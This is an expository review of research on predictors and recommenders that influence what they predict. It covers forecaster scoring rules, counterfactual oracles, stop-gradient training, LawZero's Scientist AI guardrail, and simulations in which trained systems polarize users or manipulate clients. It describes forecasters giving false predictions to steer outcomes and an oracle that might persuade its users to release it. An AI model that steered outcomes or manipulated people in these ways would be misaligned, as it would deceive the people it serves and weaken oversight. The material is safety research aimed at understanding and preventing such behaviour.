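Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in *Decision Scoring Rules* that a contract that rewards good recommendations can give the adviser a strict incentive to reveal only one other thing, the expected value of the recommended action. If the contract also gives the adviser a strict incentive to state the chance of a particular disaster, for example, it gives the adviser a reason to make bad recommendations. Suppose the best available plan has ten equally likely outcomes, while another plan is certain to end badly. If the client pays for accurate forecasts using a quadratic score, the adviser expects to be paid ten times as much for recommending the plan that is certain to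 fail.

To learn the expected value, the client can sell shares in the project at rising prices. Suppose each share pays $1 per unit of value, and the price starts at zero and rises by $1 with each share sold. An adviser that recommends plan A will buy shares until the price reaches $50, which is what it expects a share to pay. The client can infer the plan's expected value from the 50 shares the adviser buys. Those shares cost $1,250 and pay $2,500 on average, for a profit of $1,250. With plan B, the adviser would buy 38 shares and make only $722, so it still prefers to recommend A. (A real client could divide all these sums by a large number.) If there are several advisers, Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the client should not let them sell shares short, because an adviser that did so could profit when the project goes badly.

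Boeken and colleagues show that a client can also reward accuracy if it knows that the expected values of any two actions differ by at least a certain amount. It pays the adviser according to the value of the outcome and adds a bonus for accuracy that is too small to change the recommendation. On a scale where 100 counts as 1, plans A and B have expected values of 0.50 and 0.38, so the gap is 0.12. The table shows what happens if the bonus is a multiple of 1 minus the squared error:

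| Largest possible bonus | Adviser's expected pay for plan A | Expected pay for plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.575 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.33 |

With a bonus of up to 0.1, the adviser recommends A and has a reason to forecast its chance of success correctly. If the bonus can reach 1, the adviser recommends B instead, because B's greater predictability outweighs its lower value. This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, which covers cases where two actions are so close in value that even a tiny bonus could lead the adviser to recommend the worse one.

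Another of Boeken and colleagues' proposals extends their charge for inaccuracy to conditional forecasts. The charge leaves out error due to chance, and the client needs at least two similar cases for each action. With the options that succeed 50% and 25% of the time, the expected charge is zero whether the adviser is honest about both or understates the better one's chances, so the adviser neither gains nor loses by lying. Giving the adviser a small share of the client's results as well would break the tie in favor of the better option. The client wouldn't need to know how far apart the options are, because the expected charge for an honest forecast is zero for either one. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard in practice to establish that a forecast affects the outcome only through the client's choice.

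Every scheme that pays for value requires the client to say what outcomes are worth. Hudson points out that this is often difficult, and that the method can fail if an outcome changes what the client values or the client's ability to report it. For example, an adviser paid according to how satisfied its clients say they are could benefit from making them easier to satisfy. Unless the client subtracts a baseline, the adviser also receives a share of what the client would have earned anyway.

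Some advisers have a stake in the decision they advise on. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a private banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier proposes a compensation rule that adjusts the forecaster's pay so that the pay plus the private benefit equals a proper score. If the forecaster gains the equivalent of $50 when the mayor books the hall, the mayor can pay an ordinary proper score and deduct $50 for a booking.

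The mayor has to know what the forecaster stands to gain. If the mayor knows this only roughly, some incentive to lie remains, but Boutilier proves that there are limits to how far the forecaster will misreport and how much the mayor can lose. The mayor also sees whether it rains whatever the decision, whereas a client who chooses plan B never sees how plan A would have done.

### Making forecasters compete

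Hudson proposes consulting at least two forecasters and rewarding each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. The rewards add up to zero. If the client takes a more predictable option, every forecaster's score rises by the same amount, so none gains an advantage. The client doesn't have to choose at random or state how much it values each outcome.

In a version of the earlier example with two forecasters, both know that the options succeed 50% and 25% of the time. For each option, the client looks only at the more favorable forecast, then chooses the option whose forecast is higher.

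- If both forecasters are honest, the client takes the better option and each forecaster earns zero.
- If one reports 20% for the better option and the other is honest, the client still takes the better option, and the liar loses 0.09 to the honest forecaster.
- If both report 20%, the client takes the worse option and each earns zero. But either of them could now report the true 50%, which would make the client take the better option, and win 0.09 from the other.
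- If one reports 60% for the worse option, the client takes it, and the liar loses 0.12 to the honest forecaster.

Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report (an equilibrium), the client takes its preferred option and all the forecasts for that option are honest. No other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this, so a developer is unlikely to create the right incentives by accident. The client can also average the forecasts instead of using the more favorable one if there are two forecasters, but averaging can fail with three or more because one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the others.

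Forecasts for rejected options can still be somewhat wrong. A client who wants honest forecasts for several options can choose at random among those they find acceptable, so they never have to risk a disastrous one.

Hudson imagines an intensive care unit where patients of a certain type die 90% of the time without extra care and 20% of the time with it. A single forecaster that minimizes squared error scores better if these patients don't get the extra care, because its expected error is then 0.09 instead of 0.16. It therefore claims that the extra care would raise the death rate above 90%, and the unit withholds it. A second forecaster could gain by exposing this lie.

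Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated client was more likely to take actions with more favorable forecasts. Hudson deliberately encouraged manipulation during training by adjusting each model according to how its forecasts changed the client's choice.

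Models trained without competition made the most accurate forecasts for the actions the client took. Their accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply, and from that point the client's results stopped improving. Models trained to compete became more accurate on both measures, and the client's results kept improving. The competitor was either an exact copy of the model or a slightly different version, made by randomly switching off parts of the network.

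In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the client. Competition between slightly different versions of a model removed this behavior faster and more completely than training that stopped rewarding influence over the client's choice. Competition against an exact copy worked about as well as that training.

The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the same things. Hudson's experiment with slightly different versions suggests that small differences do little harm, but larger ones can bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose one forecaster knows that the true figures for the client's two options are 50% and 25%, while its rival believes they are 45% and 49%. If the informed forecaster is honest, the client takes the better option and it wins 0.0025. If it instead reports 40% for the better option, the most favorable forecasts for the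 two options are the rival's 45% and 49%, so the client takes the worse one. The informed forecaster then wins 0.058, because the rival was badly wrong about that option. As with the solar expert, it gains from the rival's mistake only if the client acts on it.

### Scoring recommendations against an outside outcome

Sometimes a client can judge a recommendation without following it. *Beyond Self-Resolution*, published in July 2026, proposes scoring an adviser by the value the recommended action would have had, given an outcome that the advice cannot affect.

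Suppose a grower asks whether to plant early or late. Early planting yields 100 without a late frost and 20 with one, while late planting yields 70 either way. If the adviser puts the chance of frost at 30%, its average score is 76 for recommending early planting and 70 for recommending late planting. It therefore recommends early planting, which is also better for the grower. The grower can work out the score from the weather records even if they ignored the advice.

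The method requires the client to know how each action would turn out in each case. The grower has a table of yields, but the client choosing between plans A and B has no such table and can find out whether a plan would succeed only by trying it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* says that its method does not cover choices like this by itself. The client would first need another scheme, such as random choice, a secret signal or competing forecasters, to supply a suitable outcome.

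The proposal's wider purpose is to stop advisers from influencing the evaluation of their own work. In the paper's main example, a company receives proposals from several contractors to move a computer system. The company could ask a single language model to read the proposals, pick a contractor, judge whether the work succeeded and set the payment. A persuasive proposal might then sway the verdict as well as the choice. The paper recommends letting the proposals influence the choice, but basing the verdict on evidence the contractor doesn't control, such as hidden tests and later audits. Using one model to choose and another to evaluate isn't enough if the second model also reads the winning proposal.

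*Beyond Self-Resolution* also calculates how much influence by the adviser over the verdict a client can tolerate. Let ε be the largest possible difference between the probability of any verdict and its probability under an evaluator the adviser cannot influence, and let L be the difference between the highest and lowest possible payments. The financial advantage of honest advice then shrinks by at most 2Lε, and the paper gives an example in which it shrinks by exactly that much. Half of the loss comes from advisers changing the verdict, and half from their saying what a biased evaluator already prefers.

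If payments range from $0 to $1,000 and ε is 3%, the loss can reach $60, so honest advice that would otherwise earn $50 more than flattery might earn less. Larger payments can outweigh a contractor's private interest in winning the job, but they can't correct the bias in a verdict. If the company multiplied all payments by ten, honest advice would earn $500 more than flattery under a fair evaluator, but the possible loss would rise to $600.

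## Training designs meant to remove the incentive to steer

A client can change only how a human forecaster is paid, but the developer of an AI predictor also decides which outcomes the system learns from and how each outcome changes it. Several designs use that control to remove the incentive to steer. They don't require the developer to put a value on every outcome or, as zero-sum scoring does, to set up rival forecasters. The problem remains open, and *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists performativity among the fundamental issues with oracle AI.

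### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle". They deliberately assumed the worst about the system: it is far more intelligent than its users, and at least one of its possible answers would lead them to release it from confinement. The design has four steps:

1. A user asks about something measurable, such as a company's profit next year.
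2. The oracle answers, and a random process decides whether to hide the answer. The chance of hiding it is small.
3. If the process hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the real result and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people see the answer.

Let E be the event that the answer stays hidden, and F the quantity in question. The reward is

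I_E × S(F, answer),

where S is the scoring rule and I_E equals 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't. The best answer is the average value of F given E, and no answer can change that average. A manipulative answer works only on people who read it, and in those cases the reward is zero whatever they do.

Suppose the risk of a run on the newspaper's bank is 8% if the paper prints no forecast. A counterfactual oracle would report 8%, and printing that figure would raise the risk to about 9%. A forecaster that minimizes squared error would instead announce that a run is certain.

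The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which is often what people want from a warning. In the flood example, it would report a 30% risk, because the council leaves the barriers in storage if it sees no forecast. After reading the forecast, the council puts the barriers up and the risk falls to 10%. The forecast is too high once the council acts, but it correctly describes the danger of doing nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) also says that predictions of risks should be self-defeating. In its version of the oracle, answers disappear only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so people can read all the real ones.

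The answer is less useful to someone who needs to know what will happen once it is published. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was published, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after the network predicted 6, whereas a prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones, where the profit formula implies that the average squared error levels off at about 19.

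For some questions, the cases where the oracle's answer is hidden contain nothing to learn from. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if someone tests the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden. They also warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden. The first oracle might then forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer, which could itself be self-fulfilling.

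The design also makes learning slow. If the process hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns only from that one, and its users must do without it even if they urgently need it. The design also requires an automatic scoring system that the oracle can't manipulate.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, always shows its answer but must choose it from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This limits what the oracle can say but doesn't remove the incentive to steer. For example, an oracle asked which stock will rise most can make investors buy the one it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions for this design are those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely.

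### Training that treats the outcome as given

A developer can instead let people read every answer but adjust the system as if its answers had no effect. Training that counts the influence on donors pushes the charity's forecast from the correct 0.6 up toward 0.8. If training instead holds the real chance f fixed, the slope of the error is

2 × (p − f),

which is zero when the forecast is correct, so the forecast stays at 0.6.

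Training on historical records automatically removes the incentive to steer. If the training program simulates how readers react, the developer can apply a stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as a constant when calculating how to adjust the model.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast that such training leaves unchanged must be correct. When the real chance is held fixed at f(p), only a report of f(p) gets the best expected score, so training stops changing p only if p = f(p). Retraining holds the outcomes fixed in this way, which is why it led the charity's forecaster to 0.6.

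They prove related results for two other settings. In the first, a forecaster's regret is the score it loses by being inaccurate, with the real chances held fixed. Average regret shrinks toward zero exactly when the average prediction error does. The second is a prediction market, where traders bet on an outcome and the price serves as the forecast. If each trader has little weight in the market, the price settles close to a correct forecast, because no trader can gain much by using the price to influence the outcome.

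Several forecasts may be correct. In the bank example, the forecast drifts down to 10% if training starts just below 60%, and climbs to 90% if it starts just above. Oesterheld and colleagues think that such a system could be safer than one that maximizes its score, because it doesn't choose between correct forecasts to pursue a goal. But the safety of the depositors' savings then depends on an arbitrary starting value.

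A developer can also bring steering back by accident. Suppose the highest correct forecast for the bank were 95% instead of 90%. The developer trains several models from different starting values, publishes each one's forecasts for a while, and keeps the most accurate model. The model that settled at 95% has an expected squared error of 0.0475, compared with 0.09 for the one that settled at 10%. The developer therefore keeps the model whose forecast will probably ruin the bank, even though no training run rewarded influence.

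### Blocking credit along chosen paths

Developers sometimes want to reward a system for some of its effects on the world but not others. A recommender should get credit for finding articles that people like, but not for changing their tastes to make them easier to please. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call things like a user's tastes "delicate" because it is hard to say what state they should be in, and a system that deliberately influences them can easily do harm. They propose removing the system's incentive to influence such things, so that nobody has to decide which tastes users ought to have.

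The method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under a default action. Here is an example with two feeds, where the ordinary feed is the default:

| Feed shown today | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Clicks tomorrow with the tastes the default would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Provocative | 5 | 9 | 6 |

A system that maximizes total clicks shows the provocative feed, which gets 14 clicks, over the ordinary feed, which gets 12. Under the path-specific objective, the provocative feed counts for only 11 clicks, so the system shows the ordinary one.

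The same method covers forecasts if the developer treats readers' behavior as the delicate part. The best forecast is then the probability the event would have under the default. This is the counterfactual oracle's answer if the default is to publish nothing, and the forecast ordinary retraining would produce if the default is to republish the previous forecast. The developer therefore has to choose the default based on what the forecast is for.

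A system with no incentive to influence users can still influence them. If the provocative feed had received 7 clicks today, the system would have shown it anyway, and users' tastes would have changed as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but not under random fumbling. They suggest that people's political beliefs might be fairly stable, but say that proving stability is an open problem.

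The figures in the table's last column are also hard to measure. For the provocative feed, an experimenter would need users who had seen that feed but kept the tastes of users who hadn't. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't identify these effects beyond a single time step. The developer must therefore rely on a causal model of the users, and if that model is wrong, the system may still be rewarded for changing them.

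### The Scientist AI design

The most ambitious of these proposals is Scientist AI, from the nonprofit LawZero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad set of starting assumptions (the prior) and a fixed collection of data. Before training, another program rewrites most of the source text as records of who claimed what, so the predictor learns that someone made a claim and must separately estimate whether the claim is true. The rewriting is also meant to keep the predictor from imitating the goals and deceptions in human writing.

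LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates steering with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then makes the prediction accurate by throwing the game. To prevent steering, LawZero proposes a rule called consequence-invariance, under which nothing in training may reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of what happens, or what someone expects to happen, when people use its answers. The rule covers the measure of error, the method of adjusting the model, and the choice of which saved version to keep.

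The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing the training error into two parts. One part fits the predictor's beliefs about the past, including causes and natural laws, to the data. The other fits its predictions about the future to those beliefs, with a stop-gradient so that errors about the future can't alter beliefs about the past. If people later record the effects of a published forecast, those records can enter the data for a new training run as ordinary observations. Successive versions can therefore still form a feedback loop, but training doesn't reward any version for its own influence.

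Bengio and colleagues illustrate a more formal version of the rule with a marker that moves one step left or right each round. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast if the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is correct, so a predictor could steer the marker to position 10 by announcing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

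The formal rule applies to relabelings of future events that leave the past and the prior unchanged, such as swapping left and right. Training must treat a predictor and its relabeled version alike, so it can't favor steering the marker to 10 over steering it to −10. The relabeling also leaves the Bayesian posterior unchanged, so any pull toward 10 must be matched by an equal pull toward −10. But the symmetry doesn't rule out steering the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image. It may also offer little protection in cases like the bank, since a run and a quiet month are not mirror images.

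### Choosing and withholding forecasts

In Scientist AI, a program outside the predictor, called the "scaffold", chooses among correct forecasts. It can use the predictor to estimate the chance of a bank run if it published 10%, 60% or any other number, and so find the forecasts that would remain correct after publication. If there are several, it must choose by explicit rules that people have audited, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there are none, as in the flood example, it can publish the forecast that would be closest to correct.

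The designers still have to decide what counts as harm, just as the client who fined the forecaster for a bank run had to know which outcome was worse. The advantage is that they state this judgment in a rule that others can inspect.

Before releasing a forecast, the scaffold also runs a check called a guardrail. The predictor estimates the chance of a specified harm both if the scaffold releases the forecast and if it releases nothing. If releasing the forecast would raise the log-odds of the harm (the logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by more than a set limit, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

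In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to serious harm, so the scaffold withholds it. The check would also distinguish between the newspaper's possible forecasts. If the risk of a run is 8% without a forecast, publishing a forecast of 10% multiplies the odds of a run by about 1.3, while publishing one of 90% multiplies them by about 100.

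The comparison assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where it is dangerous need a separate analysis. A flood warning is such a case, because the street is most at risk when the council receives no warning.

### What the safety argument assumes

The check fails if the predictor underestimates the harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the check in place, would raise the risk of a specified harm above an acceptable level. They prove that

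chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If all the predictors that could exist before training are grouped into narrow bands with similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

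The proof is short, and the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 critical exchanges each, with the predictor wrongly approving all 10,000 exchanges. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 1 in 10^20,000. They argue that C is small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for being dangerous.

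The theorem doesn't require independence, and Bengio and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration. But the calculation may make the danger look much rarer than it is. A single false belief, such as that long conversations never harm anyone, could lead a predictor to approve all 10,000 exchanges. They reply that such a belief would conflict with other evidence and should therefore also be rare, but they haven't measured how rare. They acknowledge that neither R nor C can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

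The argument also assumes that the ideal Bayesian predictor would be safe with the check in place. Many forecasts that each pass the check could still add up to serious harm. The prior and the data must also be neutral. The theorem doesn't cover errors caused by a lack of data, or deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the program that rewrites the training text, but no finished algorithm.

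### How steering could arise anyway

Hudson lists four ways in which a system could come to steer outcomes even if its developer never adjusted it to do so:

- The system searches over possible predictions and chooses the one with the highest expected score, either because someone designed it that way or because it learned to.
- Some process other than gradient descent (the usual method of small adjustments) selects systems that steer. Examples are choosing among many trained models, which researchers have tested in simulations, and economic competition.
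- The system learns only from historical data, but after deployment it recognizes that it can influence outcomes and does so to make its predictions more accurate.
- Developers create powerful systems by a method other than gradient-based training.

A stop-gradient controls how training adjusts a system, but a system that has learned to pursue accuracy can still consider its influence when it searches for an answer. The counterfactual oracle's reward, by contrast, depends only on answers that no one reads, so even a perfect search for the highest reward finds no benefit in steering. This holds only if the system pursues that reward, because a system that had learned to value accuracy in general could still steer.

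For Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden search process would have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors to cause serious harm, and that the theorem already covers such patterns. They also want the predictor to support its harder judgments with statements in ordinary language, which people can check, though they concede that the system might have knowledge it never puts into words. The same reply has to address steering that arises through generalization. The predictor practices forecasting the effects of its own answers, so its influence would not be new to it at deployment, but that practice teaches it how to steer as well as how to forecast honestly.

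Their reply on selection is more direct, since the training rule forbids developers to keep a saved version on the grounds that its forecasts did well after release. This would prevent the developer's mistake in the bank example. But the rule doesn't apply to customers, who may still favor predictors that steer if they choose predictors by whether their forecasts come true.

The argument may not apply to other training methods. Bengio and colleagues say that training the predictor through its own interactions with the world, with feedback on the results, would bring back the pressure to steer that their design excludes. The design still allows the scaffold to search databases or run other tools if it uses the results only to improve the answer to the current question.

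*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects to this restriction in an earlier version of Scientist AI. It argues that a system can't discover the correct causal model without either acting or making causal assumptions, so a predictor that never acts will fall behind systems that explore. A commenter replied that simple assumptions can help, such as that causes generally precede effects. The 2026 paper assumes that the data will eventually reveal enough about causes, and it allows the data to include records of experiments performed by people or other programs. A predictor can learn causal facts from those records, but it can't choose the experiments itself.

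According to the same critique, safe predictions could still lead to unsafe actions. If someone asked how to cure cancer, the system might list steps that include building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail would block that answer only if the designers had specified the relevant harm and the predictor detected the risk.

Another commenter, in an online discussion of *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, questioned the distinction between predictors and agents, arguing that a program that rates chess moves is a classifier but becomes a chess player once someone plays the moves it rates highest. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their predictor can be an agent. They claim only that the predictor's ratings would not be biased toward any result, and they leave the safety of such agents to future work.

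## Simulations of recommender loops and of systems that learn to steer

Researchers have used simulations to test whether learning systems start to steer people on their own. Most of these simulations are of recommender systems, which predict what people will click on and also decide what they see. Even a recommender that isn't rewarded for influencing people can distort the data it learns from.

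### How a recommender preserves its own mistakes

Suppose a site has two items, and visitors would click on either of them 10% of the time. The system shows each item to 100 visitors. By chance, the first gets 12 clicks and the second gets 8, so from then on the system shows only the first. After another 900 views, the first item will have about 102 clicks from 1,000 views, and its estimated click rate will have fallen from 12% to about the true 10%. The second item's estimate stays at 8% because nobody sees it any more. The system will go back to the second item only if an unlucky run pushes the first item's rate below 8%, which has about a one in eight chance of ever happening.

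The loop therefore corrects estimates that are too high but not those that are too low. Someone who saw only the totals, 102 clicks against 8, might conclude that visitors greatly prefer the first item. The system is like a client who never tries the option that an adviser has talked down, and the remedy is the same: show the second item to a few visitors at random.

### Users whose tastes never change

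*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates this kind of loop with communities of 100 users and ten new items in every round. Each user has fixed tastes and would get a fixed value from each item. Users know 98% of that value in advance, on average, while the recommender has to infer it from their choices. In each round, a user picks one item they haven't had before, weighing its apparent value against its place in the list. An item in tenth place has to look more than six times as valuable as the top one for the user to choose it.

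Four of the recommenders were simple versions of real methods. They ranked items by overall popularity, by how well the items' attributes fitted the user, by what the user's friends had chosen, or by patterns in everyone's past choices (matrix factorization). For comparison, a fifth recommender put items in random order and a sixth ranked them by their true value to each user. Chaney and colleagues either trained the systems once or retrained them every round on all the choices so far, which earlier recommendations had influenced.

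The study measured sameness by matching each user with the most similar other user and dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Similar people should make somewhat similar choices, so the useful baseline is the level of sameness under the sixth recommender. After a single round of training, sameness rose slightly above that level and then fell back. With constant retraining, it kept rising under all four realistic methods, without a matching gain in value. The users who lost the most value also tended to be those whose choices had become most like their match's.

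When Chaney and colleagues instead compared randomly chosen users, ranking by popularity made them most alike and ranking by attributes made them least alike. Matrix factorization made users about as similar as ranking by attributes did, but it concentrated their choices on fewer items.

People's tastes were fixed in this model, so the added similarity was entirely in their choices. The result depends on people favoring items near the top of the list, because otherwise the ranking would have no effect. Chaney and colleagues report that it held under other assumptions about how strongly position matters. They also reweighted past choices to correct for the influence of earlier recommendations, and in a preliminary test this made users' choices less alike and gave users more value.

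### Users whose tastes drift

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, assumed instead that recommendations change what people like. In their simulation, a user's interest in an item went up by a small step after a click and down by the same step if the user saw the item and ignored it. The step differed between items, and for about half of them it was negative, so a click made the user less interested. They asked whether interests would end up arbitrarily far from where they started.

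Jiang and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, a user's interest in any item the system keeps showing will drift without limit. The condition is that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below that level. Even random recommendations will then eventually push interests to extremes. But if the user's reaction pulls interest back toward a resting level, as boredom might, interest can stay within limits whatever the recommender does. Whether interests drift without limit therefore depends on the user model, and the recommender affects only how fast they drift.

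The simulation compared how fast one user's interests drifted under different recommender systems over 5,000 rounds, with five of 100 items shown in each round. Drift was fastest under a system that was given information about which interests would grow most quickly. It was slower under a system given the user's exact current interests, slower still under two standard methods that learn from clicks while trying out unfamiliar items, and slowest under random recommendations. Under every system except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items.

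Perfect knowledge of the user led to faster drift than learning from clicks. A little random error in the system that knew the user's interests made the drift faster still, because the system happened to recommend items whose appeal grew more quickly. Larger errors slowed the drift. A steady supply of new items stopped the drift under random recommendations and under both learning methods, but not under the two systems with perfect information.

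These comparisons could help a designer who already knows that users' interests are self-reinforcing. They aren't evidence that interests behave this way, and Jiang and colleagues point out that a platform can't observe interests directly.

### What a system gains from predictable users

In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that systems built to maximize clicks get more of them by making their users more predictable. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes the worry that a system will choose recommendations for their long-term influence on a user as well as for the user's current interests.

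The gain comes from concentrating a reader's interests. For example, one reader might click on 30% of political articles and 30% of sports articles, while another clicks on 50% of political articles and 10% of sports articles. Their average interest is the same, but a system that knows their tastes gets 30 clicks per 100 articles from the first reader and 50 from the second, by showing the second only politics. The system would therefore get more clicks by changing the first reader's tastes to match the second's, even though the reader would be no more interested in the news overall. A forecaster scored by squared error similarly gains by making an outcome more certain.

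But a system may never learn to steer, for example if it trains only on historical records, even when steering would improve its performance.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if training would never lead a system to act on it. They built very simple tests to see what makes a system start acting on a hidden incentive.

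In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But a forecast above 0.5 for one of them removes the variation in the other in the next round, so the system can accept a larger error now to get a smaller one later. Systems trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. With large populations, the systems often learned to make the high forecast, even though the measure of error had not changed. The developer who kept the most accurate of several bank-run forecasters made the same kind of selection.

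In a second test, a system chooses in each round whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating loses half a point immediately and adds a full point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues rewarded the system only for the current round, so it should never have cooperated. Population-based training often made it cooperate anyway, even when the training selected copies based on just one round at a time. Their explanation is that a copy that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it is receiving the benefit when selection happens. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, also led to cooperation, without any selection. In three of five runs, the system cooperated 80–90% of the time. Rewarding a system only for immediate results therefore doesn't guarantee that it will ignore its influence on later ones.

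Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving each copy to a different duplicate of the environment every round, so that the benefit of one copy's investment went to another. This mostly worked in the two tests, but with small populations and frequent selection, the copies still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It didn't work well in a larger simulation of news recommendation, where showing an article made readers more interested in its topic and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Krueger and colleagues built these effects into the simulation, so they occurred under any recommender. Population-based training made the system accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership faster and moved readers' interests further. Among equally accurate systems, those trained this way caused extra change only when accuracy was above 60%.

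Krueger and colleagues found that a routine engineering choice can be enough to produce influence, even though they never rewarded it directly. Hudson, by contrast, deliberately trained forecasters to manipulate a client to test a fix.

### Polarizing simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. A recommender trained this way gets credit for the later effects of its early choices, so it has a clear incentive to steer users' tastes. They say that such a system exploits "user tampering" if it ever recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations didn't change tastes.

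One simulated system shows a reader 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. In the simulation, seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisan readers more likely to click on articles from their own side. This assumption is a simplified version of a research finding that people who see a lot of opposing political content on social media can become more polarized.

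The system's strategy for left-wing readers had three phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried out left-wing and centrist articles to learn what kind of reader it had.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these readers rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it showed left-wing articles to readers who were now more partisan.

It did the opposite for right-wing readers. Centrists' tastes did not respond to its choices, and it gave them what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with partisan readers it had not been trained on.

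Suppose a reader starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, and ten right-wing articles are enough to raise the reader's click rate for left-wing ones to 75%, the highest the simulation allows. Showing thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks. Showing ten right-wing articles and then twenty left-wing ones would bring 16, with 1 from the first ten and 15 from the other twenty. If right-wing articles had no effect on the reader, the second strategy would bring only 9.

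A much simpler system earned similar rewards by picking sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with the most successful one. Deliberately polarizing users therefore added little reward, but the Q-learning system learned to do it every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. They had chosen Q-learning because it is certain to find the best strategy eventually, even if the advantage is slight. Commercial systems use less exact methods on far larger problems, so they might miss a gain this small or find a bigger one.

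*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a deployed video recommender trained by reinforcement learning on users' responses. It increased watch time by about 0.6% in live tests. The increase could have come from finding better videos or from changing what people wanted to watch.

### Estimating changes in taste before release

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to separate those two explanations. They trained a model on records of what a platform showed people and what those people chose, then used it to predict how people's tastes would develop under a new recommender. Their method then scores the recommendations by the tastes users would otherwise have had, as Farquhar and colleagues' method does.

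Two baselines stand in for those tastes. One is the tastes users had at the start. The other is the tastes they would have developed if they had received random recommendations, which Carroll and colleagues treat as an approximation to having no recommender at all. They tested the method on simulated users who chose more consistently when their tastes lay in certain regions, so a recommender could gain by moving them there. The table gives average engagement over a session, scored by each set of tastes:

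| What the recommender maximizes | Scored by the tastes it produced | Scored by initial tastes | Scored by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| The sum of all three scores, long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

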